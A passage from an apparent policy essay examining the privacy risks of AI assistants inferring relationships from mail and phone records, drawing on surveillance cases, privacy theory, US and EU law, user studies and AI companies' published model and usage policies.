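A controlling partner usually knows the other person's friends and relatives already, so a ranked list of close contacts is no use to them, but they don't know what has changed. A first call to a lawyer, or a sister who has suddenly started writing every day, could reveal that someone is planning to leave before they have told anybody. These signs are common and easy to notice. One in ten of the MetaPhone volunteers had phoned a legal service, most of them presumably for ordinary reasons, but a suspicious partner is unlikely to consider those first. A stalker who knows only about the victim's past could learn a good deal about their present life from a list of current contacts, since friends' addresses give a rough idea of where a person lives.

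Money is a poor measure of these losses. The FBI received 21,557 complaints of harassment or stalking in 2025, nearly twice the 11,672 of the year before, and reported losses averaged only about $1,300 per complaint. If L is measured in dollars, the formula makes business email compromise about a hundred times more important per case, which can't be right when some stalking victims are in physical danger. Of the 2025 complaints, 763 mentioned AI. The totals don't show how many of the culprits were partners, or whether any used a tool to work out whom the victim was seeing.

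The closest documented case to a boss with a bad purpose comes from organised crime. The US Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General (DOJ OIG), examined the FBI's exposure to modern surveillance in *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Mitigate the Effects* (2025). The audit describes a crime family leader who suspected an employee of informing for the FBI and searched the employee's call log for numbers that might belong to law enforcement. It also mentions an online search for one of the numbers, but the details, including any results, are blacked out. The audit doesn't explain how the leader got the log.

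This is the simplest kind of relational inference, with one log and one question. An assistant would have helped the leader very little, saving perhaps an hour. It would be more help to a boss with several hundred employees and only a vague suspicion.

### Groups with bulk records

States and large criminal groups can obtain records on thousands or millions of people at once. The FBI calls this danger "ubiquitous technical surveillance", which it defines as collecting and analysing data on a large scale for the purpose of "connecting people to things, events, or locations". This definition is close to that of a derived inference. Some FBI and CIA officials called the threat "existential".

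The most serious example in the audit dates from 2018, when the FBI was working on the case against the Mexican drug lord known as El Chapo. Someone connected to his cartel told an FBI agent that the cartel had hired a hacker. The hacker watched people going in and out of the US embassy in Mexico City and picked out several of interest, including the FBI's assistant legal attaché. The hacker used the attaché's phone number to get the phone's location and a list of calls made and received. According to the FBI, the hacker also used the city's cameras to follow the attaché and identify the people the attaché met. The agent on the case told the auditors that the cartel used the information to intimidate and, in some instances, kill potential sources and witnesses.

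Some details of the case are unclear. The story of the hacker came from a person with links to the cartel, and the audit doesn't give the number of victims. An appendix uses the vaguer phrase "intimidate and/or kill". It also describes the phone itself as compromised, while the main text mentions only data obtained with the phone's number. Reuters faced the same ambiguity in *Sinaloa cartel used phone data and surveillance cameras to find FBI informants* (2025), and its editors replaced "hacked phones" in the headline with "used phone data".

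The cameras are the bigger complication for the question of inference, because if one shows an FBI official sitting down with a cartel accountant, nobody needs to analyse call records to see that they know each other. The call list may have told the hacker whom to look for, or it may have added nothing. The case is good evidence that exposed relationships can get people killed, but much weaker evidence about how much of the damage came from combining records.

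No assistant was involved, and a cartel that can hire a hacker doesn't need one. The auditors were more worried about less sophisticated countries and criminal enterprises, and wrote that commercially available technology had made it easier than ever for them to exploit such weaknesses. One of their examples is card payment records, which companies sell with the names removed. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found in 2015 that four transactions were enough to identify the cardholder 90% of the time.

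The largest known theft of relationship data in recent years was from AT&T, the American phone company. Between April 14 and 25, 2024, thieves copied files from its account with a cloud storage provider, according to the company's regulatory filing, reproduced by Board Cybersecurity (2024). The files recorded calls and texts from May to October 2022 and one day in January 2023. OPB's *AT&T says call and text data was stolen* (2024) reports that they included nearly all of the company's mobile customers. They listed the numbers each customer had been in touch with, how many calls and texts there were, and the total length of the calls for particular days or months, but not the content of the calls or texts. Some records also had codes for the mobile masts involved.

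It is unclear how much timing information the files contained. AT&T described them as totals, while Krebs lists timestamps among the data that Wagenius, one of the thieves, boasted of having. With totals alone, a thief can rank someone's contacts and find most people's partners, as the MetaPhone researchers did by counting calls. But the thief would need the time of each call to see who phones whom at midnight or who answers within a minute.

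FBI leaders warned agents that hackers had probably taken months of their AT&T call and text logs, and that these could link investigators to their secret informants, according to Bloomberg's *FBI has warned agents it believes hackers stole their call logs* (2025). A security team inside the bureau found numerous informants whose contact with agents could be exposed. The stolen files did not include messages sent through encrypted apps. The FBI declined to tell Bloomberg whether the theft had compromised any informants.

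Unlike the thieves, the bureau's team already knew who the informants were and only had to check which of them appeared in the logs. A thief with an agent's log would have to pick them out from colleagues, relatives and other contacts. Suppose the log has 300 numbers, 3 of which belong to informants, and the thief has the same hypothetical test as the employer. The test would flag about 18 numbers, two or three of which belong to informants. The groups that can do the most with such an unreliable inference are the ones that care least about hurting the wrong person. A newspaper couldn't publish based on this list, but it would be very useful to a cartel willing to threaten all 18 people.

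The AT&T thieves don't seem to have done this. They made their money by threatening to publish the stolen data. AT&T paid about $370,000 of the more than $2.5 million in ransoms the group collected from its victims, who included other customers of the same cloud provider. Krebs (2026), in *Canadian Man Pleads Guilty in Snowflake Extortions*, quotes the Justice Department on a second attempt to extort one victim, in which the group's Canadian member, Connor Moucka, used stolen data belonging to a government officer and to the immediate family of a former one. Someone had evidently worked out or looked up whose relatives would be worth threatening. After Moucka's arrest, Wagenius posted what he claimed were the call logs of Donald Trump and Kamala Harris.

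Wagenius made only about $1,500 from selling stolen data. A court sentenced him in September 2026 to 70 months in prison and ordered him to pay $294,978 in restitution, according to the Justice Department's *Former U.S. Soldier Sentenced for Hacking and Extortion Scheme* (2026). Perhaps buyers didn't know what to do with a hundred million customers' call totals, in which case better tools for interpreting such records would have raised the price. Or the attention may have scared buyers off.

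A rule for hosted assistants would hardly affect thefts of billions of phone records. Counting calls doesn't require a language model, and the thieves are unlikely to upload the records to a company that keeps logs and answers subpoenas. The rule could do more in small cases, such as a crime boss who pastes in one employee's phone bill and asks which numbers might belong to the police.

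## Does stating an inferred relationship breach privacy?

The losses in the last section came from what somebody did with an answer, such as stealing money or threatening an informant. But people also object to disclosures that nobody acts on. If Ana's assistant told the whole finance department that she and Dev seemed close, she could reasonably complain even if nothing else happened. Whether the assistant breached her privacy is less clear, because it used only messages already in her mailbox.

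### The case against special protection

The argument against guarding inferred relationships starts from a theorem. Let X be the real relationship (say, who approves Ana's payments), Y the records in the mailbox and Z the assistant's answer. If the assistant works out Z from Y alone, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y).

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much one thing reveals about another. By the data-processing inequality, no way of processing the records can reveal more about the relationship, on this measure, than the records themselves do. Ana is already allowed to read every message, so in this sense she learns nothing new from the answer. A rule that lets her read the messages but keeps the conclusion from her looks arbitrary.

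Common sense also supports the argument. People infer relationships all the time, and offices would barely function if they didn't. A new employee who works out which manager approves orders hasn't invaded that manager's privacy, so it would be odd if her software couldn't tell her the same thing.

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model also draws on general knowledge. If someone asks for help with an email requesting sick leave, a model can guess their role, how they get on with their manager and something about their health, although the request contains little information about these. If K is that general knowledge, the limit becomes I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y, K). The correction is fair, but it doesn't help Ben and Chloe much, because most adults know how offices work, and a reader who has both Y and K learns nothing more about X from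 Z.

A better reply is that the theorem doesn't account for the effort of working something out. For example, the number 8,051 determines its prime factors, 83 and 97, so by this measure someone who has the number learns nothing from being told them. Much of the encryption on the internet has relied on similar numbers with hundreds of digits. Publishing the factors of such a number would add zero bits of information, but it would let strangers read messages encrypted with it.

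The theorem also applies only to someone who has the records. If six people are equally likely to be the approver, a stranger needs log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits of information, to identify the right one. The answer "Ben" gives the stranger up to 2.6 bits, but it gives Ana none if she has read and understood her mail. So the no-new-information argument is strong when a user asks about her own mailbox but fails when the answer goes to somebody else.

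The appeal to everyday inference has a different weakness. Suppose a colleague stops drinking at office parties and has several hospital appointments. Anyone may privately conclude that she is pregnant, but most people would think it wrong to announce this before she does. Ordinary manners therefore already distinguish between drawing an inference and stating it. But nobody minds hearing that Ben approves payments, even if the speaker inferred it, and announcing the pregnancy would be just as wrong for someone who had read about it in a letter. The announcement is wrong mainly because of its subject and audience, and less because the speaker inferred the pregnancy.

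### Effort and aggregation

"Practical obscurity" is the legal term for the protection people get when information about them takes effort to gather. It comes from a 1989 US Supreme Court case, *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*, in which journalists sought the FBI's summary of one man's criminal record. Courthouses and police stations held the individual entries, and many were open to the public. The Court still refused to order the summary's release, reasoning that a single computerised file exposes a person much more than papers scattered across the country.

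The same reasoning applies to an office of 200 people, which contains 19,900 pairs. If a human investigator needed an hour of reading to judge each pair, mapping who gets on with whom would take about ten years of full-time work. No employer would pay for that, so employees have never needed a rule against it, but an assistant could make it affordable.

But obscurity is awkward to defend as a right. It never protected Ana from the colleague at the next desk, who sees a lot with no effort. It protects crooked managers as well as honest ones, and in the 1989 case it kept information from journalists. It also shrinks as tools improve. Once everyone knows that assistants can read mailboxes, it is harder for people to claim that they expect their messages to stay scattered.

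The legal scholar Daniel Solove gives a reason for concern that depends less on effort. In *A Taxonomy of Privacy* (2006), he treats aggregation, or gathering information about a person, as a harm separate from the disclosure of any single piece. People give out facts one at a time, to different audiences, and judge each disclosure by what that one fact reveals. Somebody who combines the facts can learn far more than the person expected to reveal. Solove adds that such compilations are often misleading because they lose the original context. Dev's late-night messages could mislead in this way, since the shift rota that explains them is in a different file.

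On its own, though, this objection would rule out too much. An organisation chart combines pieces of information, and so does almost every useful summary, including the one Ana needs when Ben is on holiday. Solove explains how harmless pieces can become harmful when combined, but an assistant also needs some way to tell harmful combinations from useful ones.

### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) and the book *Privacy in Context* (2010) that protecting privacy means making sure information flows in ways that fit the norms of the setting in which people shared it. This often does not require secrecy. For example, when a patient tells a doctor about a rash, the doctor may tell a specialist but not the patient's employer.

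Five parameters describe a flow of information: the subject (whom the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the transmission principle (the terms on which the information passes, such as "in confidence" or "because the recipient needs it for work"). If a flow departs from the established norms in any of the five, Nissenbaum presumes that it breaches privacy until someone justifies it.

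The table applies this to Ana's mailbox. The assistant is the sender in every row.

| Recipient | Information | Subjects | Terms | Does it fit office norms? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Who approves payments | Ben, Chloe | She needs it for her work | Yes |
| Ana's successor | Who approves payments | Ben, Chloe | They need it for their work | Yes |
| A supplier | Who approves payments | Ben, Chloe | The supplier wants its money sooner | Doubtful; many firms give suppliers only a shared accounts address |
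| A thief with Ana's password | Who approves payments | Ben, Chloe | None | No |
| Ana's successor | Whom Ana is close to | Ana, Dev | Curiosity | No |
| Ana | Whether Ben and Chloe have fallen out | Ben, Chloe | She wonders whether to copy both into an email | Unclear |

Four rows contain the same information about the same two people, but the verdict changes with the recipient and the terms. An assistant therefore can't tell from the sentence alone whether "Ben approves payments" is sensitive. This also answers the no-new-information argument fairly directly, because a flow of information can break a norm even if it adds little or nothing new.

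The theory is hard to apply to the last row. In some offices a kind colleague would warn Ana about the quarrel, and in others nobody would mention it. Offices have had no time to develop norms about what software may disclose. Nissenbaum sensibly allows a new kind of information flow if it serves people's interests and the purposes of the setting better than the old one did, but someone has to judge whether it does, and colleagues may disagree.

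Inference also makes it unclear who the sender is. An assistant might infer from Ben's ten replies to Ana that he approves payments, though he never told her so. A norm about passing on what Ben told Ana doesn't clearly cover that inference. One workable substitute is to ask whether a discreet colleague who had the same access and had worked out the answer would tell this recipient. This test works well for single questions but badly for a map of relationships among 200 people, because no colleague has been able to draw one.

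### A right to reasonable inferences

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, who study technology law and ethics at Oxford, are more concerned with whether a conclusion is justified. In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), they argue that European law gives people much less control over what companies conclude about them than over the data they hand over. Their proposed right covers "high-risk" inferences, which are hard-to-verify conclusions that invade privacy or damage reputations and that organisations use for important decisions. A company would have to explain in advance why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant to its purpose, and whether the data and method are reliable. The person could challenge the result afterwards.

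This would handle Ana's two cases sensibly. "Ben approves payments" is not high-risk, because she can check it by asking Ben. "Ana and Dev are a couple" could damage both of them, and nobody can easily disprove it. A company would also struggle to call it reliable, because even a good test for partners flags far more contacts who aren't partners than contacts who are.

The proposal has gaps as a rule for assistants. It concerns important decisions, but an assistant's answer to a curious colleague may not lead to any decision. Dev also can't challenge a conclusion he never sees. Reliability is only part of the problem. The PRIVA-SEE phone app's inference about the participant's pregnant sister-in-law was correct, but telling the wrong person would still have been a breach.

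### American law

US courts have accepted the argument about effort, but only as a limit on the government. The Fourth Amendment bans unreasonable searches, and a search usually requires a warrant. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police tracked a car by GPS for 28 days. Five of the nine justices thought this invaded the driver's privacy, although anyone could have seen each journey from the street. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court reached the same conclusion about seven days of location records from a phone company. It reasoned that following someone for long periods used to be "difficult and costly and therefore rarely undertaken".

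The mosaic theory is the idea that harmless pieces of information can add up to a search. The appeals court in *Jones* borrowed the image from the government, which had long used it to justify withholding harmless-looking documents.

The U.S. Supreme Court's newest ruling, *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), concerned a bank robbery in Virginia. Police obtained a warrant for Google's records of every phone near the bank around the time of the robbery. They received anonymous data on 19 users, narrowed the list to nine and then to three, and got the names of those three. The government argued that obtaining two hours of location data reveals too little to count as a search. The Court disagreed, partly because even brief tracking can reveal "familial, political, professional, religious, and sexual associations", as Justice Kagan wrote, quoting an opinion in *Jones*. She also wrote that whether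 something is a search doesn't depend on how much the police learn.

The law firm Stevens & Lee, in *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy*, suggests that the ruling may end the mosaic theory in practice. If two hours of data are enough to count as a search, judges no longer have to decide how much data is needed. This is probably right for location data, but the theory still matters for phone records. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Court held that people have no protected privacy in the numbers they dial, because they give those numbers to the phone company voluntarily. Anyone arguing against the bulk collection of phone records therefore has to show that the collection as a whole differs from the individual records.

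Two federal judges disagreed about this question in December 2013, when they ruled on the NSA's bulk collection of phone records, which Snowden had revealed. In *Klayman v. Obama*, Richard Leon found the programme probably unconstitutional because records that once revealed a few scattered facts about a person now formed a whole mosaic. Eleven days later, in *ACLU v. Clapper*, William Pauley held that the programme was lawful because collecting a huge amount of unprotected information doesn't turn the collection into a search. His position is the legal version of the no-new-information argument. The Supreme Court never settled the disagreement, and Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* observes that even after *Chatrie* the Court has not fully explained why dialled numbers have less protection than location history. The Court also hasn't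 decided whether the government may buy such data from brokers.

The legal status of email headers is uncertain. In *United States v. Forrester* (2007), a federal appeals court in California compared the "to" and "from" addresses of emails with dialled numbers. In *Chatrie*, however, the Court listed emails and calendars among the private materials that people reasonably regard as their own. The Court was making a comparison there and did not rule on headers, so lower courts may still follow *Forrester*.

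All these cases concern what the government may collect. Judges cited the relationships that records reveal as a reason to protect the records, but they said little about drawing conclusions from them, except for Leon, who also objected to how analysts searched and analysed the data. They gave third parties even less protection, because Ben can't normally object to a search of Ana's mailbox. Justice Gorsuch's separate opinion in *Chatrie* wouldn't change that. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains that he would treat location data as the user's own papers, like a diary. On that view, a mailbox would belong to Ana or her employer.

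American law does protect one kind of relationship in its own right, membership of an organisation. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court stopped the state from forcing a civil rights organisation to hand over its membership list, because exposure would have frightened members away. But the ruling limits the state's power to compel disclosure, and does not stop an employer from using calendars to work out who belongs to a union.

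The closest match to a derived inference is in the rules on government secrets. Under the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), officials may classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal "an additional association or relationship" that no single item reveals. "Relationship" here covers links between any facts, such as a code name and a place, as well as links between people. The US government therefore accepts that a conclusion can add something to the records behind it when its own secrets are at stake.

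The order also limits when officials can classify information. They must be able to identify or describe the damage to national security that disclosure could cause. They may not classify something to spare a person embarrassment, and they must leave it unclassified if they seriously doubt the need for secrecy. An operator that wanted to guard inferred relationships could sensibly adopt the requirement to describe the damage, though embarrassment matters more in Ana's case than in national security.

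### Law in Europe and California

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identifiable person. That includes "Ben approves payments", so Ana's employer needs a legal basis for producing the statement. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that personal data includes opinions, holding that an examiner's comments on an exam script are the candidate's personal data. The Court added that the same comments can also be the examiner's data. Similarly, a statement about a relationship can be the personal data of each person in it.

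The GDPR protects "special categories" of data much more strictly, including health, religion, political opinions, trade union membership, sex life and sexual orientation. Relationships are not on the list, but they can reveal information that is. In a 2022 case, C-184/20, a Lithuanian law required people who received public money to declare their interests. Officials published the declarations online, including information about each person's spouse or partner. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that data fall into a special category if someone could work out a sensitive trait from them by comparison or deduction, and a spouse's name can show a person's sexual orientation. Inside Privacy's *Special Category Data by Inference* describes the ruling as a very broad reading of the GDPR.

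In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court went further and held that the strict rules apply whether or not the information revealed is correct. A false statement that Ana and Dev are lovers would therefore also count as special category data.

In 2025, the European Commission considered narrowing this protection for inferred traits as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU rules on data and AI. According to Gibson Dunn's *EU Digital Omnibus Package*, a draft would have limited the strict protection to data that directly reveal a sensitive trait. Traits deduced by profiling or cross-referencing would no longer have qualified automatically, so a spouse's name would probably have lost its extra protection. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws* reports that the published proposal left the change out. Newman (2025), in *EDPB chair relieved changes to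 sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*, quotes Anu Talus, chair of the European Data Protection Board, as "quite relieved". Negotiators provisionally agreed on the AI half of the package on May 7, 2026, but by June the two halves had "diverged sharply", according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026).

Since February 2025, another EU law, the AI Act, has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission's guidelines confine the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices. So a manager may not use software to detect anger in two employees' voices, but the ban doesn't cover a model that infers from their emails that they have stopped speaking to each other.

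California's privacy act counts inferences as personal information if a business draws them to create a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics, behaviour, attitudes or abilities. The state's attorney general confirmed in 2022 that people may ask to see such inferences, even when a business drew them from public information. The act has fully covered employees since 2023. Regulations that took effect in January 2026 also require a business to assess the risks before it uses automated processing to infer things such as an employee's reliability or behaviour from systematic observation. Relationships are on neither list. A profile that describes Ana as close to Dev would probably be covered as a description of her behaviour, but a single answer that nobody adds to a profile might not be.

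Apart from the American protection for membership lists, none of these laws protects a relationship simply because it is a relationship. The table shows how they apply to two sentences an assistant might produce.

| Law | Who must follow it | "Ben approves payments" | "Ana and Dev are a couple" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth Amendment | US police and other government bodies | No rule about the conclusion | No rule about the conclusion |
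| Executive Order 13526 | US officials handling government information | Secret only if disclosure would damage national security | Secret only if disclosure would damage national security |
| GDPR | Most organisations handling data about people in the EU | Ordinary personal data | Special category |
| California's privacy act | Larger businesses | Personal information if it goes into a profile | The same, and sensitive if it concerns sex life or orientation |

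### What people expect and accept

Requiring the consent of everyone an inference concerns would be too strict for ordinary work relationships. Ben could stop Ana from learning who approves her payments, and either party to a quarrel could stop a manager from hearing about it. Ana also didn't need Ben and Chloe's consent to keep their emails or think about them. They might still object that nobody asked them about the inferences, and that objection does show that Ana's permission can't settle the matter for Ben.

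Consent also assumes that people can foresee what they are agreeing to. Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond PII* with 240 American adults. Each participant read four short invented comments and rated how likely a model was to be able to infer each of eight traits, such as age, income and relationship status. Only one trait was inferable from each comment. Participants recognised it 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. Only 8% recognised all four, and 14% recognised none. Relationship status was among the easier traits, recognised over 60% of the time, and occupation was the hardest, at 21%.

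Participants then tried to rewrite each comment so that a model could no longer infer the trait. They succeeded 28% of the time, compared with 50% for ChatGPT given the same instructions. Most people paraphrased, which rarely worked because it left the clue in place. In one test, a privacy tool changed "my wife" to "a family member", and the model still guessed that the writer was married.

The comments were invented and the participants knew that the study concerned privacy, so people may do better or worse with their own messages. Ben's position is still harder than the participants', because they could see the whole text and knew which trait to hide. He would have to guess what his replies reveal when someone combines them with Chloe's absence from the copy field.

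Monteiro and colleagues studied which inferences people accept once they see them. They built a tool that drew inferences from 18 regular users' own ChatGPT histories, and had the participants rate 215 of the inferences. People were generally comfortable (a mean of 4.0 out of 5) and more curious than upset, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising received the lowest ratings, with a mean of 1.74. Intrusive inferences that didn't surprise them averaged 3.17, which fits Solove's point about expectations.

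Participants' discomfort had more to do with error than with exposure. They rated 22 of the uncomfortable inferences as inaccurate and 15 as accurate. They also objected when the tool drew on material they had entered for another purpose. One participant, who used ChatGPT mainly for work, didn't think it needed to remember anything about family.

Participants were more protective of inferences about relationships than of any other kind. They rated their comfort with three possible uses, again out of 5.

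| Who would use the inference | All inferences | Interests | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's provider, to improve conversations | 3.75 | 4.17 | 3.11 |
| Advertisers | 2.58 | 2.89 | 2.09 |
| Outside tools acting for the user | 2.34 | 2.61 | 2.03 |

Participants were 1.06 points less comfortable with the provider using inferences about relationships than inferences about interests. Across all inferences, they were 1.17 points less comfortable with use by advertisers than with use by the provider. So the type of information and the recipient mattered about equally, which is roughly what contextual integrity predicts. But the relationship figures come from only 35 inferences, half of which the tool had picked as especially sensitive. The participants were mostly young and used AI heavily. Their ratings within each category varied so much that Monteiro and colleagues warn against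 blanket bans on any category.

In Wang's study, by contrast, people were about equally concerned about every trait a model could infer, including relationship status. This may be because they were judging invented strangers, and it is easier to be relaxed about a stranger's marriage than about one's own. The difference may also arise because marital status is a single fact about one person, while Monteiro's participants were judging descriptions of how they got on with people they knew. Those people had typed nothing into ChatGPT, and nobody asked them how they felt about the descriptions.

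## What do assistants' current rules say, and what do models do?

The law rarely protects a relationship as such, so the rules Ana's assistant follows come mostly from the company that made it. AI companies publish two kinds of document. One describes how the model should behave, and the company trains the model towards it. Such training can in principle make an assistant tell Ana's successor who approves payments but not mention Dev. The other is a usage policy, which lists what customers may not do. The company enforces it mainly by warning people or suspending their accounts, usually after they have broken it.

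How well either kind of rule covers inferred relationships depends on whether it applies to conclusions the assistant draws as well as stored data, to ties between people as well as personal traits, and to the user's own mailbox as well as data about strangers.

### OpenAI's instructions to its models

The Model Spec describes how OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wants its models to behave. The October 2025 edition ranks instructions by authority. Nobody can override a "root" rule, but users can switch off a "user" rule by asking. OpenAI (2025) also says its models should never facilitate mass surveillance, and commits to safeguarding "individuals' privacy in their interactions with AI". Read literally, this commitment protects Ana, who talks to the assistant, but not Ben, who doesn't.

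The 2025 Spec's section on privacy goes further. It tells the model not to answer requests for private or sensitive information about people, even if it is somewhere online. It also warns about an assistant that researches a named person with many tools, combines what it finds and draws intrusive inferences, so it covers inferred information fairly directly. The model is supposed to weigh how sensitive the information is, what harm could follow and what the user seems to want it for. Judging the user's purpose is a weak test, as the Wagenius case suggests.

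The Spec has been much more relaxed about material the user supplies. By default, the model should translate, summarise or analyse text that a user pastes in, on the assumption that the user has the right to share it. An example in an earlier edition recommends answering a user who pastes in a text conversation between their wife and her friend and asks what each of them is feeling. This default is sensible for most people, who want help understanding a message they received, but a controlling partner would make a very similar request. A connected mailbox falls between the two cases, because Ana never pasted in Ben's replies and her assistant fetched them itself.

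OpenAI published a new edition of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganised the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm. The part most relevant to relationships is a new section on memory and context, which the German trade site KIberblick describes in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). Under this section, the model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available". It should keep what the user said separate from what it inferred, and when something is unclear or sensitive, it should state its assumption or ask.

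An assistant following these rules would probably tell Ana that Ben "seems to approve payments, judging from his replies", rather than state it as a fact. That would help her, since she could check with Ben. But the rule as described separates the user's own words from the model's guesses, and Ben's emails are neither.

The new section also adopts contextual integrity by name. Something that suits a private answer may not belong in an email, an office chat message or a shared document. In the Spec's example, a woman has told the model that she is pregnant, and a draft to her colleagues must not reveal it. Under the same principle, the assistant could discuss Dev with Ana but would leave him out of a handover note for her successor. In the earlier example, it would also have kept the wrong inference out of the team summary, where it became a record.

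Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two editions and complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. The pregnancy example seems to have this problem, because the woman disclosed her pregnancy herself and hardly anyone would defend announcing it for her. A harder case would be one where a user asks in private why a colleague keeps leaving early, and the model works out from a shared calendar that she is pregnant. A rule about drafts and shared documents doesn't settle that case, because only the user would see the answer.

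Mowshowitz also found that the explanation of root rules now emphasises "exposing private personal information", where it used to emphasise physical harm. He thinks this is a bad change overall. It may be a small improvement for third parties, because neither a user nor an employer can switch off a root rule. If "Ben and Chloe have stopped speaking" counts as private personal information, Ana's employer can't instruct the model to report it, but otherwise the employer probably can.

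Two other parts of the Spec apply to wrong answers. The 2025 edition listed "sharing inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person" among the risks OpenAI wanted to reduce, partly by having the model express uncertainty. A false claim about Ana and Dev fits that description. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update in August 2026 clarified how the model should handle false or unsupported premises. Someone who asks "why did Ben and Chloe fall out?" has assumed that they did, and a model that looks for reasons without checking that assumption will find some even if they didn't.

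The advice about openness contains some tension. Mowshowitz summarises the new guidance as telling the model to work context into its answers silently or naturally where possible. KIberblick reports that the model must answer fully and correctly if a user asks how it used context. A model can follow both instructions, but Ana would then have to suspect that it had inferred something before she could ask about it.

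### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

In January 2026, Anthropic published what it calls a constitution for its assistant, Claude. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's reliance on rules of action with Anthropic's reliance on character and virtue. The constitution lists privacy and freedom from undue surveillance among the values Claude should weigh against others, such as people's access to information. Anthropic also asks Claude to use good judgment about the interests of people who aren't giving it instructions, which is the closest any of these documents comes to protecting Ben.

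Judgment can cover cases nobody anticipated, including most derived relationships. But Ben and his employer can't find out in advance what Claude would tell Ana about him, and two versions of the model could weigh the same request differently without breaking any rule.

### What customers may not do

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is more explicit about relationships than the other major companies' rules. It forbids customers to target or track a person without consent by monitoring things such as their "communications, or associations". The ban covers both live monitoring and "analysis of previously collected data". An employer who used staff calendars to find out who was organising a union would clearly break it, even though the calendars were already on the employer's own system.

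It is less clear whether the ban applies to Ana. Her assistant analyses previously collected communications, and Ben never consented. The policy makes exceptions for analysis that people have agreed to, for aggregated or anonymised analysis and for journalism, among others, but none covers an ordinary user asking about her own mail. Her request is presumably allowed because finding an approver isn't "targeting or tracking" Ben, but that depends on how broadly one reads those words.

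Other clauses restrict conclusions more directly:

- Customers may not build or support techniques that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Unlike the EU's ban, this one isn't limited to particular places or to biometric data. Taken literally, it would forbid asking whether Ben sounds annoyed with Chloe, which is probably not what Anthropic intended.
- Customers may not score people on their "trustworthiness or social behavior" without notifying them or getting their consent. A program that ranks colleagues by how reliably they reply might count. A tie-strength score, which rates a relationship, probably doesn't.
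- Customers may not use biometric data to infer trade union membership. Meeting patterns aren't biometric, so the union organisers have to rely on the tracking ban.
- Customers may not compile profiles of people for sale or disclosure without their agreement, but only where this furthers some other prohibited use. The last condition takes away much of the clause's effect.

The policy has separate requirements for high-risk decisions, including hiring, promotion and evaluating a worker's behaviour. A qualified person must review the model's recommendation, and the worker must be told that AI was involved. This could have helped the 19 employees in the earlier union example. But the requirements don't apply to internal research or analysis that isn't itself the final recommendation. An employer who asks only for a map of who has lunch with whom, and then makes the decision alone, doesn't have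 to notify the workers under this part of the policy. The tracking ban still applies, but the workers are unlikely to find out if the employer breaks it.

Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* gives examples for agents that act on a user's behalf. It rules out analysing personal information to build profiles based on people's "protected attributes, sensitive characteristics, or personal circumstances". A marriage or an affair might be a personal circumstance, but the page doesn't mention relationships. It also forbids monitoring people's online activities "without notification or consent". The main policy requires consent, but an employer could read this wording as permission to monitor staff after notifying them in the staff handbook. The page addresses one part of the mailbox problem by banning agents from using stored credentials to access someone else's account without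 authorisation.

OpenAI's Usage Policies, in the edition that took effect in October 2025, explicitly restrict some inferences. Customers may not classify people by their social behaviour or personal traits, including by inferring sensitive attributes, or infer emotions at work or school except for medical or safety reasons. They also may not monitor or profile people's private information without authorisation. These rules fit relationships only loosely, because an attribute belongs to one person, but they still give fairly sensible results. "Ana and Dev are a couple" comes close to a sensitive attribute, "Ben and Chloe are furious with each other" is an inference about emotions at work, and "Ben approves payments" is neither.

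Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy, which applies to Gemini, is the least specific. Its December 2024 edition forbids using personal data without legally required consent, and tracking or monitoring people without their consent. It doesn't mention inferences. The first rule doesn't protect Ben if the law doesn't require his consent to an inference, and whether the second does again depends on what counts as tracking.

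| Document | Conclusions | Relationships | The user's own mailbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Warns against intrusive inferences; separates what users said from what the model concluded | Not named | Lenient with material the user supplies, stricter about where it goes next |
| Claude's constitution | Left to judgment | Left to judgment | Left to judgment |
| Anthropic's Usage Policy | Bans some scores and emotional inferences | Names "associations" | No clause |
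| Anthropic's page on agents | Bans some profiles | Perhaps, as "personal circumstances" | Bans unauthorised use of other people's accounts |
| OpenAI's Usage Policies | Ban inferring sensitive attributes, and emotions at work | Perhaps, as "social behaviour" | No clause |
| Google's Prohibited Use Policy | Not named | Not named | No clause |

The usage policies work best against an employer with a lot to lose, who has a contract with the AI company and lawyers who read it. They do little against a thief in Ana's account, who is already breaking the law and whose conduct would get her account suspended. The behaviour documents would work better here if the model could tell the thief from Ana. The 2025 Model Spec acknowledges a version of this problem in products that other companies build on OpenAI's models, where the model can't tell whether there is a user separate from the developer.

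OpenAI's newest agents make the question harder because they don't wait to be asked. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents that work across whatever apps the user connects, with a separate check before they act. That check would be useful if an agent were about to wire money, but it may not flag a morning summary that says Ben seems to be avoiding Chloe.

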